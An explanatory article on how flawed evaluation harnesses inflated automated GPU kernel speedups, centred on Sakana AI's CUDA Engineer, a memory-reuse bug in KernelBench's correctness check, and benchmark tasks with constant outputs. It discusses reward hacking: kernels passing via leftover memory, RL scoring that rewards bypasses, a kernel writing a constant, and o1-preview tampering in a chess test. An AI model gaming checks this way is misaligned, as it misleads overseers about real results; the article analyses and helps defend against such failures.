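# Automated optimization claims undone by flawed evaluation harnesses

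## What an evaluation harness checks and how a speedup is computed

Automated optimization uses computer programs to search for faster code or better algorithms. One program, today usually built around a large language model, proposes thousands of candidates. A second program, the evaluation harness, runs each candidate, tests whether its output is correct, measures its performance and returns a score that determines whether the candidate gets reported. Several announced results have shrunk or vanished once people examined how the harness computed that score. The best-known case is a set of speedups for graphics processors that the company Sakana AI announced in February 2025, some of which came from a bug in its harness.

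### The search loop

A model writes a candidate program. The harness tests it and, if it passes, times it. The search program keeps the fastest candidates and prompts the model to write a better one, giving it those candidates along with error messages and timings. This repeats until the budget runs out.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes Sakana's system, in which a group of language models writes four proposals at a time. Their prompt contains up to five earlier correct programs, ordered from slowest to fastest so that the models can learn what made the later ones faster. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, describes a longer search. The program runs eight attempts in parallel, starts each new one from an earlier attempt that it picks according to speed, and gives most of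 the models 300 attempts per problem.

Models can speed up more programs when they get repeated attempts. In *KernelBench*, the paper behind the benchmark that both of these teams used, Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 to speed up 100 programs. It beat the existing version on 4% of them with one try per program and on 37% with a hundred tries. The researchers also gave error messages and timings back to a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, over ten rounds, which raised its success rate on the same programs from 36% to 72%.

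Repetition also makes a fault in the harness more likely to affect the result, even if nobody intends to exploit it. Suppose that one candidate in 200 trips a bug that makes it look extremely fast. In 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one candidate trips the bug is 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78%. The loop keeps the highest-scoring candidate, so it selects that one and bases the next proposals on it.

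A harness for this kind of search consists of a correctness check, a timer, and a baseline, which is the existing implementation the candidate has to beat. Each involves choices that are easier to follow with some background on the hardware.

### Graphics processors, kernels and rounding

A graphics processor (GPU) is a chip that carries out thousands of small calculations at once. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on it, such as adding two lists of numbers or multiplying two matrices. Programmers write kernels for NVIDIA's chips in CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C and C++. Most AI researchers instead use PyTorch, a Python library. They can request a matrix product in a single line, and PyTorch calls a kernel that specialists have already tuned. The data are tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. A tensor's shape is its size along each dimension.

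People want machines to write kernels because good ones are scarce and valuable. METR roughly estimates that optimized kernels save hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more worldwide. Ouyang and colleagues point out that five years passed between the publication of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and the first highly efficient kernel for its central operation.

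A harness allows a kernel's output to differ slightly from the expected output, by an amount called the numerical tolerance. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so adding the same values in a different order gives a slightly different sum. Faster kernels very often change the order, so a harness that required exact equality would reject nearly every useful candidate.

The choice of error tolerance matters because code can run faster by computing with less precision. PyTorch's *CUDA semantics*, a page of the library's documentation, gives the example of multiplying two matrices with 10,240 rows and columns each. On an NVIDIA A100, the multiplication takes 0.11 seconds at ordinary precision and 0.016 seconds in a format that keeps fewer digits. The largest error, as a fraction of the average size of the outputs, rises from 0.000039 to 0.0022. Depending on its tolerance,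 a harness would either credit the second version with a sevenfold speedup or reject its output as wrong.

### KernelBench and its correctness check

KernelBench became the common testing ground for this work. Its original version contains 250 tasks in three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as one matrix product. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, which a good programmer might fuse into a single kernel to avoid writing intermediate results to memory. Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks, AlexNet among them. (The maintainers later repaired many of the tasks, in Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*.)

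Each task comes with a reference implementation in PyTorch and a function that generates random inputs of a fixed shape. The benchmark has no stored answers or expert-written kernels to compare with. The harness runs the reference and the candidate on the same random inputs and compares their outputs. It treats the reference's output as correct and its running time as the baseline.

The harness repeats the comparison on five random inputs, and the candidate must match on all five. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's post on the benchmark, *KernelBench*, gives the tolerance as 0.01, both in absolute terms and relative to the size of the value. The benchmark's developers call this "generous" and say they chose it to leave room for lower precision and alternative algorithms. They also defend the fixed shapes. They wanted to produce specialized kernels cheaply, so a kernel that works only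 for the task's one shape counts as correct.

Passing five tests does not prove that two programs are equivalent. No procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, as Ouyang and colleagues note, and random testing is the usual practical substitute. To check whether five inputs were enough, they tested 100 generated kernels on five inputs and again on a hundred. No kernel was right on some inputs and wrong on others. In both runs, 50 kernels passed every test and 19 failed every test by giving wrong values. The remaining 31 crashed, failed to compile or produced output of the wrong shape.

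That is decent evidence that ordinary mistakes show up at once, but much weaker evidence about a search that has hundreds of chances to find a gap. All hundred inputs came from the same generator and had the same shape, so drawing more of them would not have exposed a flaw they all shared.

*The FM Agent* (2025), a paper on a later optimization system, tightens the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 to better match the demands of production use. If error is measured as in PyTorch's matrix example, the looser tolerance would accept both versions of the product, while the tighter one would accept only the slower version. Two teams can therefore report results on KernelBench but use different standards for a correct kernel.

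### Timing a kernel

GPU operations run asynchronously. When a program calls one, the main processor places it in a queue and moves on to the next line of code without waiting for the GPU to run it. A timer that starts before the call and stops after it therefore measures how long it took to queue the operation. PyTorch warns that measurements are inaccurate without synchronization, which means waiting for the GPU to finish. A reply in a thread on the library's forum, *Cons of using torch.gpu.synchronize()*, likewise says that a timer without synchronization measures the dispatch and launch of a kernel instead of its execution.

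The standard remedy is to put one marker in the GPU's queue before the kernel and another after it, wait until the GPU has passed both, and read off the time between them. KernelBench does this. It runs each program three times as a warm-up, since first runs often include one-time overhead, then times 100 runs and takes the mean. Ouyang and colleagues found that the standard deviation across those runs stayed below 3% of the mean, so random noise is a minor concern. But the timings can still contain a systematic error. If the timer misses part of the work, it will miss that part in all 100 runs, and the results will still look stable. This can happen when a kernel puts its work in a second queue (CUDA calls these queues streams) while the markers are in the first.

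### From two times to a speedup

The speedup is a ratio:

speedup = baseline running time ÷ candidate running time

If the reference takes 2 milliseconds and the candidate takes 1, the speedup is 2x. A value below 1 means the candidate is slower. The ratio cannot fall below zero, but it has no upper limit. A kernel that skips the work and returns after 0.02 milliseconds scores 100x against this reference, and one that returns after 0.002 milliseconds scores 1,000x.

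A speedup depends as much on the baseline's running time as on the new kernel's. PyTorch can run the same code in its default mode, Eager, or through torch.compile, which tries to optimize the code first. On Level 1, Ouyang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's first attempts beat Eager on 12% of the tasks and torch.compile on 38%, because torch.compile adds a fixed overhead that is large relative to the time tiny operations take. On Level 3, OpenAI's o1 showed the opposite pattern, beating Eager on 12% of the tasks and torch.compile on 4%. Only the baseline changed in each comparison. METR adds that both baselines are weak by industrial standards, since the references are plain PyTorch code rather than the hand-tuned CUDA that a large AI company would run.

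To score a model over many tasks, KernelBench uses a measure called fast_p:

fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel whose speedup exceeds p) ÷ (all tasks)

With p at 0, fast_p is the share of tasks with a correct kernel. With p at 1, it is the share with a kernel that is both correct and faster than PyTorch, and with p at 2, the kernel must be correct and more than twice as fast. Because fast_p only counts tasks, a single absurd speedup value can add at most one task to the count. It also doesn't show how large the gains are, so many teams report an average speedup too.

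Here the choice of average can make or break a headline. Take 100 tasks, of which 95 run at a true 1.5x and 5 at a false 100x:

| Way of summarizing | With the 5 false results | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 6.4x | 1.5x |
| Geometric mean | 1.9x | 1.5x |
| Median | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| Share of tasks above 2x | 5% | 0% |

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the speedups divided by their number, so the five bad entries account for 500 of the total of 642.5. The geometric mean is the hundredth root of the product of the speedups, so large values affect it less but still count. The median is the middle value, and the bad entries do not change it. This makes it the safest headline figure of the three, but a paper can report an accurate median while some of its individual results are nonsense.

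The reported speedup also depends on which tasks are included and how slow results are counted. Lange and colleagues report a median speedup of 1.34x over all 250 KernelBench tasks and 1.52x over the 186 on which their system at least matched PyTorch. METR takes the geometric mean and uses the reference implementation whenever every attempt is slower, so no task can score below 1x. This is reasonable for measuring what a user would gain, since a user would discard a slow kernel. However, METR's averages (1.81x for o3-mini, a model from early 2025) are therefore not comparable with the one-shot results of Ouyang and colleagues, whose median speedup on Levels 1 and 3 was below 1x.

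### Four ways a claim can fail

If a harness accepts a wrong output, the reported speedup is invalid because the ratio compares the runtime of code that does the work with that of code that doesn't. Testing with different inputs, other shapes or a tighter tolerance will often expose a false acceptance, as will reading the code.

The output can also be correct while the measured time is wrong, because the timer stopped early or missed work in a queue. The kernel may still be a good one that runs at an ordinary speed. Correctness tests cannot catch this error, however strict they are. Sometimes the error is evident because the reported time is shorter than the chip would need to move the data.

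A poor task or a poor baseline is harder to identify, because every number may be accurate. One Level 1 task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal. The reference builds the whole diagonal matrix and carries out a full matrix multiplication. Ouyang and colleagues found a generated kernel that instead multiplies each row by the matching diagonal entry and runs 13x faster. They present this as an algorithmic improvement, and it is one, since the model had to find a method that skips the irrelevant zeros. But most of the speedup comes from the reference being wasteful. A programmer who noticed the same thing could have avoided the full multiplication in ordinary PyTorch, without writing a kernel.

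Finally, the result can be correct and the baseline fair, but the gain may still matter little. The search for faster code costs money. METR calculated that optimizing a KernelBench task with o3-mini pays for itself only after the code has run for an average of 27 hours on an H100, a high-end NVIDIA chip. A kernel is also usually a small part of a larger program. If it accounts for 1% of the program's running time, making it 100x faster shortens the whole run by just under 1%.

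## Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer and the memory bug behind its speedups

Sakana AI, a startup in Tokyo, released the AI CUDA Engineer on 20 February 2025, with a paper, a website for browsing the generated kernels and an archive of their code. By 22 February the company had issued a correction and was revising the paper and results, because its harness had passed some kernels without properly testing whether they were correct.

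### How the system wrote its kernels

The AI CUDA Engineer starts from a task's PyTorch code and works in four stages. A language model first rewrites the code, which usually keeps a neural network's weights inside an object, as a plain function that receives the weights as inputs. Lange and colleagues, who built the system, had found that models struggled to translate the original form directly.

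A model then translates the function into CUDA. If the result fails to compile or gives wrong values, another model summarizes the error and the first one tries again, up to ten times. With this feedback, OpenAI's o1-preview could translate 89 of the 100 Level 1 tasks, up from 63 without it. For 229 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, at least one of the six models tested could translate the function.

In the third stage, the system searches for faster kernels. An ensemble of o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o writes four proposals per generation for ten generations, so each operation gets 40 sampled kernels. The prompts contain earlier kernels and profiling data that show how a kernel uses the chip. The system sometimes prompts the models for a crossover, a new kernel that combines ideas from several earlier ones.

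In the last stage, the system looks up kernels for similar operations in its archive and gives them to the models as examples. This fixed six of 15 previously failed translations, although three of the six ran 33 to 100 times slower than PyTorch. Lange and colleagues put the cost at about $15 per kernel in model fees, and the time at less than two hours.

Sakana's researchers work through one task in detail, an image-recognition network called ResNet18. The translated version mostly calls PyTorch's own routines from C++, including the computationally heavy convolutions, and has a speedup of 1.04x. During the search, the models wrote a new kernel for one small part of the network. It adds two tensors and sets the negative values to zero in a single pass, which avoids writing the intermediate result to memory and reading it back. This and some further tuning raised the network's speedup to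 about 1.4x.

That is a believable gain from a standard technique. But the 1.04x version also counted as a successful CUDA translation, although it contains hardly any new CUDA. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab later listed calling existing high-level routines instead of writing a kernel as one of the common ways models game its benchmark.

### The paper's claims and the publicity

Lange and colleagues timed the kernels on an H100 and counted a task as a success if the best kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch's default mode.

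| KernelBench tasks | At least as fast as PyTorch | Median speedup on those | Median speedup on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (single operations) | 63 of 100 | 1.52x | 1.13x |
| Level 2 (short sequences) | 93 of 100 | 1.63x | 1.54x |
| Level 3 (whole networks) | 30 of 50 | 1.42x | 1.29x |
| All | 186 of 250 | 1.52x | 1.34x |

Against torch.compile, Sakana AI counted 149 successes and a median speedup of 1.49x over all tasks. A kernel that only tied the baseline counted as a success. On its website for the kernels, the company described the same result more strongly, as a success rate of about 75% at optimizing operations "better than native torch".

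Sakana publicized a much larger speedup. Clark (2025), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 401*, quotes the company's claim of speedups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch. It is unclear what a range means after "as high as". Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, took the claim to cover common operations in general and reported that the generated kernels ran between 10 and 100 times faster than the original PyTorch.

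Lange and colleagues chose 70 tasks to highlight in the charts of their AI CUDA Engineer paper, and only four have speedups above 10x. The largest speedup for a whole network is about 7x. One of the four, multiplication by a diagonal matrix, reaches 57x, but much of that gain comes from an inefficient reference implementation. In another, a 3D convolution followed by a mean and a softmax, the steps seem to cancel out and leave an output of all ones, a flaw that the Stanford lab later fixed in some Level 2 tasks.

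The largest speedups are also reported inconsistently, which a reader could have spotted without running any code. For a task that combines a 3D convolution with a normalization and a mean, the kernel ran at 112x after translation, before any search for speed. After the search, it is listed at 129x in a chart and 85x in a table. The 85x figure is below the original 112x, but a search that keeps its fastest kernel should not end up slower than it began. Another Level 2 task is listed at 14x in the chart and 21x in the table. Random noise is an unlikely cause if it was anywhere near the 3% that Ouyang and colleagues measured for KernelBench. The figures may come from separate runs.

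Lange and colleagues label 17,481 of the archive's 30,615 kernels correct. This total is probably too high, even before accounting for faults in the harness. For Level 3 they count 3,271 correct kernels and 2,249 incorrect ones, but the same row lists 2,660 kernels that failed to compile or run and 611 with inaccurate output, a total of 3,271 failures. The correct and incorrect counts for Level 3 seem to be swapped. Switching them back makes the table add up and lowers the number of correct kernels in the archive to 16,459.

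The labels matter because Lange and colleagues offered the archive as training data for other models. Any wrong kernel labeled "correct" would have become a training example of correct code.

### The discovery and Sakana's two accounts

Sakana had published its kernels, so outsiders could run them. The Twitter user main_horse did so and found that the harness failed to check some of them. According to commentary on the episode, one kernel with a very large claimed speedup actually ran about three times slower than the baseline.

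Sakana has given two accounts of what happened. One is in an amended copy of the paper, which is still dated 20 February but includes thanks to main_horse. Lange and colleagues write in it that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and so avoided the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases". They say they have made the harness more robust to eliminate such loopholes.

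The other account is a public statement. Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, a page of collected links and posts, lists it under 22 February, and Halfacree added it to his article on 24 February. Here Sakana says the exploit worked "in a number of cases". It also discloses that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and it now claims to have eliminated "many" of the loopholes rather than all of them. Sakana promises a revised paper and apologizes to readers for the oversight.

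The amendment to the paper probably came before the statement, because the amended copy still has the 57x for diagonal matrices, while Sakana announced in the statement that the results were under revision. Halfacree's original article, written before the apology, already mentions that Sakana had discarded some early results because the system reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. So the company seems to have first treated the problem as a contained bug, then learned within days that it went further.

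"A small percentage of cases" would not have been very reassuring even if it had been accurate. Suppose that 1% of the sampled kernels pass falsely, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of an operation's 40 kernels passes falsely is then 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%, and the search is likely to keep a kernel that skips most of its work. That 1% could therefore invalidate about a third of the headline figures.

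Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, later lowered the estimate, saying that preliminary results "will be closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to a Nikkei Asia headline relayed by Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. Those percentages correspond to speedups of 1.1x to 2x, so the top of the new range is a fifth of the 10x at the bottom of the old one.

The paper's medians of 1.34x and 1.52x fall within the new range. This is some evidence that the bug distorted the publicized speedups more than the typical result, but it is weak because the medians came from the same harness and Ha called his own figures preliminary. The web page that announced the system now shows the abstract of a later Sakana paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which presents a stricter benchmark.

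### How leftover memory passed for an answer

PyTorch allocates GPU memory from a pool for the tensors a program returns. When a tensor is no longer in use, its block goes back to the pool with the old numbers still in it, since clearing them would take time. The next program that allocates a tensor of the same size may well get the same block. This is harmless as long as that program overwrites every number.

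Suppose a task is to double the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, so the correct output is 2, 4, 6, 8. A candidate with a mistake, such as a wrong loop limit, writes only the first two numbers of the output.

1. The harness runs the reference. PyTorch gives it a block that contains junk from earlier work, say 7, 0, 3, 9. The reference overwrites the junk with 2, 4, 6, 8.
2. The harness saves a copy of this answer for the comparison and releases the block, which still contains 2, 4, 6, 8.
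3. The harness runs the candidate. The candidate asks for an uncleared tensor of four numbers and gets the same block.
4. The candidate writes 2 and 4 into the first two places and stops. The last two places still hold the reference's 6 and 8.
5. The harness compares the block with its saved copy, finds that all four numbers match, and accepts the candidate.

A candidate that wrote nothing at all would pass in the same way and take even less time.

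Testing on more inputs doesn't help, because the reference leaves the correct answer for each one in memory. If the next input is 5, 6, 7, 8, the reference leaves 10, 12, 14, 16 in the block, and the candidate picks up the right answer again.

Running the candidate before the reference exposes the mistake, because the correct answer does not exist in memory yet:

| Output block | Reference runs first | Candidate runs first |
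|---|---|---|
| Before the candidate runs | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 7, 0, 3, 9 |
| After the candidate runs | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 3, 9 |
| Correct answer | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Result | Accepted | Rejected |

In the second test, the candidate might get a block that holds the reference's answer from the first test. Its output would then be 10, 12, 6, 8, which is still wrong because the input has changed. So the reversed order works only if the inputs change between tests and the answer depends on them. A more thorough fix is to overwrite the output block before the candidate runs, using a value that no correct answer contains. Any element the candidate fails to write will still hold that value, so the output will be visibly wrong.

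The example assumes that the harness releases the reference's output before it runs the candidate. The bug can also occur in a harness that keeps that output, if the reference leaves a second copy of the answer in memory. Suppose the reference multiplies two lower triangular matrices, which are zero everywhere above the diagonal, and then sets everything above the diagonal of the product to zero. The product is already lower triangular, so it is identical to the final answer. After the second step, PyTorch can release this intermediate product and give its memory block to the candidate.

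### The same fault in KernelBench

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) also ran into this problem in *Kevin*, where they trained a language model on 180 KernelBench tasks to write kernels. They found that KernelBench's harness let a candidate "recycle the output tensor from the reference implementation", which had run just before it. A kernel that correctly computed only part of the output would still pass. They fixed this by running the candidate before the reference.

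The fault could have done more harm in their project than in Sakana's, because they used the harness's results to train the model itself. Their method, reinforcement learning, changes a model's weights so that it produces more of whatever earns a high score. Each kernel's score was

score = 0.3 + speedup, if the kernel is correct, and 0 otherwise.

A correct kernel that only matches PyTorch's speed scores 1.3. A kernel that does no work, yet passes the correctness check with a measured speedup of 100x, scores 100.3, so training would strongly favour it.

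The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains KernelBench, has since listed kernels that do nothing and reuse the reference's memory among the common exploits it has seen.

Sakana used KernelBench's tasks unchanged, so it may well have copied the order of the runs too. If so, the company's mistake was to trust a shared tool that other researchers also trusted. The fault also weakens one piece of evidence for the tool, Ouyang and colleagues' finding that the same 50 kernels passed whether tested on five inputs or a hundred. If their harness already had the fault, one of those kernels could have passed by relying on leftover memory, and the extra inputs would not have revealed it.

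### Why Sakana's own check missed it

In their limitations section, Lange and colleagues write that, besides using the harness, they sanity-checked their top kernels for accuracy over a range of inputs and looked for trivial or exploitative code. They also report that models had occasionally exploited weak correctness tests during their experiments.

Neither half of the check is well suited to catching this bug. Testing a range of inputs doesn't help if the reference runs first each time, as the doubling example shows. Reading the code for exploits might also fail, because a kernel with a wrong loop limit looks like an honest attempt, with no call to PyTorch, no stored answer and no interference with the timer. To reject it, the reader has to notice that the kernel doesn't compute part of the output, which takes much more care than looking for a trick.

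Running the kernel on its own in a fresh process and comparing its output with a stored answer would probably have exposed the problem. Comparing its measured time with the hardware limit, as the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends, might also have exposed it without another test. In the lab's example, multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in a 16-bit format takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion per second, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the matrices to and from memory needs at least 0.029 milliseconds. The larger of these times is the limit, so a kernel with a shorter measured time cannot have done the whole multiplication in that format.

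Lange and colleagues note that matrix multiplications were hard to speed up, which gave them a further reason to doubt very large gains on ordinary operations. A simple generated kernel that beats PyTorch's tuned code by a factor of 50 or 100 is far more likely to be wrong than to be a real improvement.

The memory bug can also produce modest speedups that a check against hardware limits would miss. A kernel that computes only half of the output, when the rest is already in memory, might run at 2x. In one instructive case, lower triangular multiplication from KernelBench, Lange and colleagues report that the search reached 4.41x with frequent crossover, but only 0.65x with less crossover and 0.49x with none.

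A real speedup of 4.41x is possible in principle, because a kernel that skips the zeros needs only about a sixth of the multiplications. The best search may have found a way to skip them. But a kernel that leaves part of its output unwritten could produce the same figure, and only retesting the kernel can distinguish the two cases. So removing the most absurd results from a table doesn't make the remaining ones reliable.

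### Whether the system cheated

Ha said that the system "cheated", and most of the coverage repeated the claim. Clark writes that it "found a way to cheat the evaluation" and in effect marked its own homework. He credits a Twitter user with the description of the memory exploit, but the sentence he quotes matches Sakana's own statement word for word. His readers therefore got the idea that the system had outwitted Sakana's flawed test from Sakana's own words.

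Clark also presents the episode as another example of behaviour that Palisade Research observed in chess. Palisade asked language models to beat a strong chess program and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes replaced the opposing program or overwrote the position on the board. These actions are hard to explain except as tampering, since they serve no purpose within the game.

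Ordinary mistakes often leave part of a kernel's output memory unwritten. Lange and colleagues count about 43% of the kernels in the archive as incorrect, so some will have this fault. The harness accepts a few of these, and the search keeps them because skipping work makes them look fast. The model writing the kernels needs no information about the harness for this to happen.

The description of the prompts also suggests that the model didn't exploit the bug on purpose. Lange and colleagues list earlier kernels with their speedups, error summaries, profiling data and general advice on optimization, but not the harness code. To exploit the bug deliberately, a model would have had to guess that the reference ran first and that its own output would be placed in the same block of memory. That is possible, since how PyTorch reuses memory is public knowledge, but a wrong index is a much simpler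 explanation.

It would help to see the model's explanation of the kernel in question. For ResNet18, Lange and colleagues print the models' explanations of three kernels, and each describes a normal optimization. If the explanation of this kernel mentioned leftover memory, that would be strong evidence of a deliberate exploit. A description of an ordinary optimization would be consistent with an accident but would not prove one, because a model's stated reasons may not match what produced the code.

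Some exploits are visible in the code. Baronio and colleagues show a kernel class that inherits everything from the reference and adds nothing, which has no plausible use except to pass the test. Another program attempts a CUDA version and falls back on PyTorch's if the attempt fails. They explain such code without assuming intent. When a task is too hard for a model, the only attempts that score above zero may be the ones that bypass it, and training then reinforces those.

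Selection could have worked similarly at Sakana, with models copying the flaw from earlier kernels in their prompts without recognizing it. Sakana was right that its system had "found" an exploit only in the sense that the search as a whole found one, as it would find anything else that raised the score.

The memory bug is better described as "a wrong kernel and a faulty check" than as "cheating". Calling it cheating blames the system and suggests that a more honest model would have avoided the bug, but an honest model that makes mistakes would have triggered it too. Reversing the order of two runs exposes the bad kernels whatever the model intended. The description may not fit the other exploits that Sakana mentioned in its apology, some of which could have been deliberate. Judging those would require the code of each kernel and the model outputs that led to it.

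## Benchmark tasks that could be solved without doing the work

Fixing the memory bug did not make Sakana's largest speedups credible. In the abstract of their February paper, Lange and colleagues reported speedups of 50x or more on two kinds of operation: multiplication by a diagonal matrix, and fused 3D convolutions, where one kernel carries out a convolution and the steps that follow it. In September 2025 Sakana published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which lists the KernelBench tasks that its researchers consider compromised because their design lets a candidate score highly without doing useful work. The list includes the diagonal task and the 3D convolutions with the most extreme speedups in February.

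For this paper, Sakana's researchers ran a newer version of their system on the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2. It again produced enormous speedups, including 51x on the diagonal task and 124x on a 3D convolution. The printed code of both kernels writes every element of the output, so neither relies on leftover memory. Both also give the right answer to the task as set, so a stricter comparison with the reference, which would have caught the memory bug, would not reject them.

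### Multiplying by a diagonal matrix

Multiplying a diagonal matrix by another matrix B only rescales the rows of B. If the diagonal holds 2 and 3, and B has the rows (1, 4) and (5, 6), the product has the rows (2, 8) and (15, 18).

The reference implementation, shown on Sakana AI's archive page for one of the February kernels, *12_Matmul_with_diagonal_matrices_adaptive_diag_matmul_base*, performs a full N-by-N matrix multiplication, although rescaling the rows would give the same result. The full multiplication takes about 2N³ operations, because each of the N² entries in the result requires N multiplications and about as many additions. Rescaling the rows takes N² multiplications. With N set to 4,096, the reference performs about 137 billion operations where 16.8 million would be enough.

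That is a factor of 8,192, but the speedup is far smaller because moving the data now takes longer than the arithmetic. The kernel still has to read B and write the result, about 67 million bytes each. At the H100's peak bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second, this takes at least 0.040 milliseconds. Sakana's kernel takes 0.05 milliseconds and runs at about 80% of peak bandwidth according to the profiler, so it is a good kernel that does all the necessary work. Its listed speedup of 54.4x implies the reference takes about 2.7 milliseconds.

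The wasteful reference accounts for nearly all of the gain. One line of ordinary PyTorch that rescales the rows would have to move the same data as the kernel, so the kernel's speedup over it would probably be close to 1x. Eighteen of Sakana's kernels tie for the fastest time on this task, which suggests that any reasonable attempt would reach that speed. Switching the baseline to torch.compile would not have exposed the problem either, since Sakana AI lists a speedup of 55.5x over that.

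The 54x speedup is very little evidence of how well the system writes CUDA, and it gives no reason to expect a similar gain on a matrix multiplication that actually needs doing. The result arguably still counts, because programmers do write wasteful code and a tool that finds the waste saves time.

The 51x kernel from September has a further weakness. It processes the matrix in blocks of 128 columns, and if the width is not a multiple of 128, the printed code appears to write zeros past the end of each row, over the start of the next one. This fault could not show up in the benchmark because the task only uses a width of 4,096, which is exactly 32 blocks.

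### Outputs that do not depend on the input

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1. It raises e to the power of each number, then divides each result by the total of the results. For a list with only one number x, the result is e^x ÷ e^x = 1, whatever x is.

One Level 2 task accidentally applies softmax to single numbers. Its reference runs a transposed 3D convolution, averages the result over the channels, adds a bias, and applies softmax across the channels. Because the averaging leaves only one channel, softmax always returns 1. The last two steps, a tanh and a multiplication by a fixed factor, turn every element of the output into about 0.76 times that factor. A kernel can write this constant and skip the convolution, which takes most of the computation.

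The 124x kernel in the September paper solves its task without doing the work, although its code includes the nested loops for the convolution, as well as the average and the bias. Softmax of a single value is always 1.0, as stated in a comment in the code, and the kernel writes that constant without using anything it has calculated. Compilers normally delete calculations that cannot affect the output, so the GPU probably never ran most of this kernel.

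The comment also shows that the model had worked out the shortcut, which is better evidence of a deliberate exploit than a wrong loop limit in a kernel. Even so, "cheating" is a strange word for it, because the model simplified an expression and explained why in the code. A human programmer who found the same redundancy in a real network would be right to remove it.

The largest speedup of February, between 85x and 129x depending on where one looks, came from a task with a 3D convolution, a group normalization and a mean. Group normalization divides the channels of each sample into equal groups and rescales every group so that its values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Take a group of n values x₁ to xₙ with mean μ and variance σ². The normalized values are

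zᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) ÷ √(σ² + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Their sum is

z₁ + … + zₙ = (x₁ + … + xₙ − nμ) ÷ √(σ² + ε) = 0

because x₁ + … + xₙ is nμ by the definition of a mean. In a group with the values 1, 2 and 6, for example, the mean is 3 and the deviations are −2, −1 and 3, which cancel.

The layer then multiplies each channel by a scale and adds a shift, which PyTorch initializes to 1 and 0, so by default this step changes nothing. The task ends by averaging each sample over all channels and positions. Every group sums to zero, so this average is zero for any input and any convolution weights. Rounding makes the computed result differ slightly from zero, but a kernel that just returns zero is well within the tolerance.

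If the shifts are not zero, the output is the average shift, which is still a constant as long as the scales are equal. Sakana may have tested a version like this, since its researchers flagged the task for output that hardly varies but not for output close to zero, which PyTorch's defaults would produce. They do not print a kernel for this task, so it is unclear whether the February kernel used the shortcut or the memory bug. Either would explain how it reached 112x straight after translation, before any search for speed.

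In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA describe a KernelBench problem whose correct output is always zero. They were using the benchmark to test their own optimization system. In Level 2 problem 80, the reference multiplies two matrices, keeps only the largest value in each row, and then subtracts the row's mean. Because each row now has only one value, that value equals the mean and the subtraction gives zero. The last step applies the activation function GELU, which maps zero to zero. Language models often used this shortcut, producing kernels that wrote zeros without multiplying anything. Hari and colleagues dropped the problem from their tests.

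### How many tasks are compromised

Sakana's researchers applied five criteria to the 200 tasks. They adapted the four numerical ones from an earlier filter by METR. For the fifth, they asked Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model from Anthropic, whether the baseline was inefficient or did redundant work. The two tables in the September paper list 88 compromised tasks, many of which fail more than one criterion.

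| Reason for exclusion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Outputs vary by less than 0.01 (standard deviation) across random seeds | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| Outputs are nearly uniform along an axis | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| New inputs change the output by less than 0.01 | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Claude judged the baseline inefficient | 11 | 63 | 74 |
| At least one of these | 19 | 69 | 88 |

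The range criterion flags some ordinary operations. Softmax over a row of 10,000 numbers returns values that average 0.0001, so a kernel that returned only zeros would normally pass under KernelBench's original tolerance of 0.01. The same happens when a task multiplies many random numbers. The product of 100 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution typically has a magnitude of around 10⁻²⁸.

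Only 26 of the 88 tasks fail a numerical criterion. The other 62 are listed only because Claude judged the baseline inefficient. Some of these judgements are plainly right, such as the one on the diagonal task, but others look too strict. One excluded Level 2 task is a matrix multiplication followed by an addition and a ReLU (which sets negative values to zero). This is a standard neural network layer, and Level 2 is meant to test fusing steps like these into one kernel. Claude also flagged the Level 1 task for RMSNorm, a normalization used in many language models. Sakana's researchers present an RMSNorm kernel among the highlights of their own new benchmark, so the operation itself is unlikely to be the problem.

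Claude also missed clear cases that the numerical criteria caught. It did not flag the baseline in problem 80, where the output is always zero, or in the task with group normalization. The numerical criteria could not have caught the diagonal task, whose output varies normally with the input, so the two kinds of check complement each other. Even together, they may have missed some tasks. Level 2 problem 24 is not on Sakana's list, but Hari and colleagues excluded it, along with problem 80, because models could exploit an unintended shortcut.

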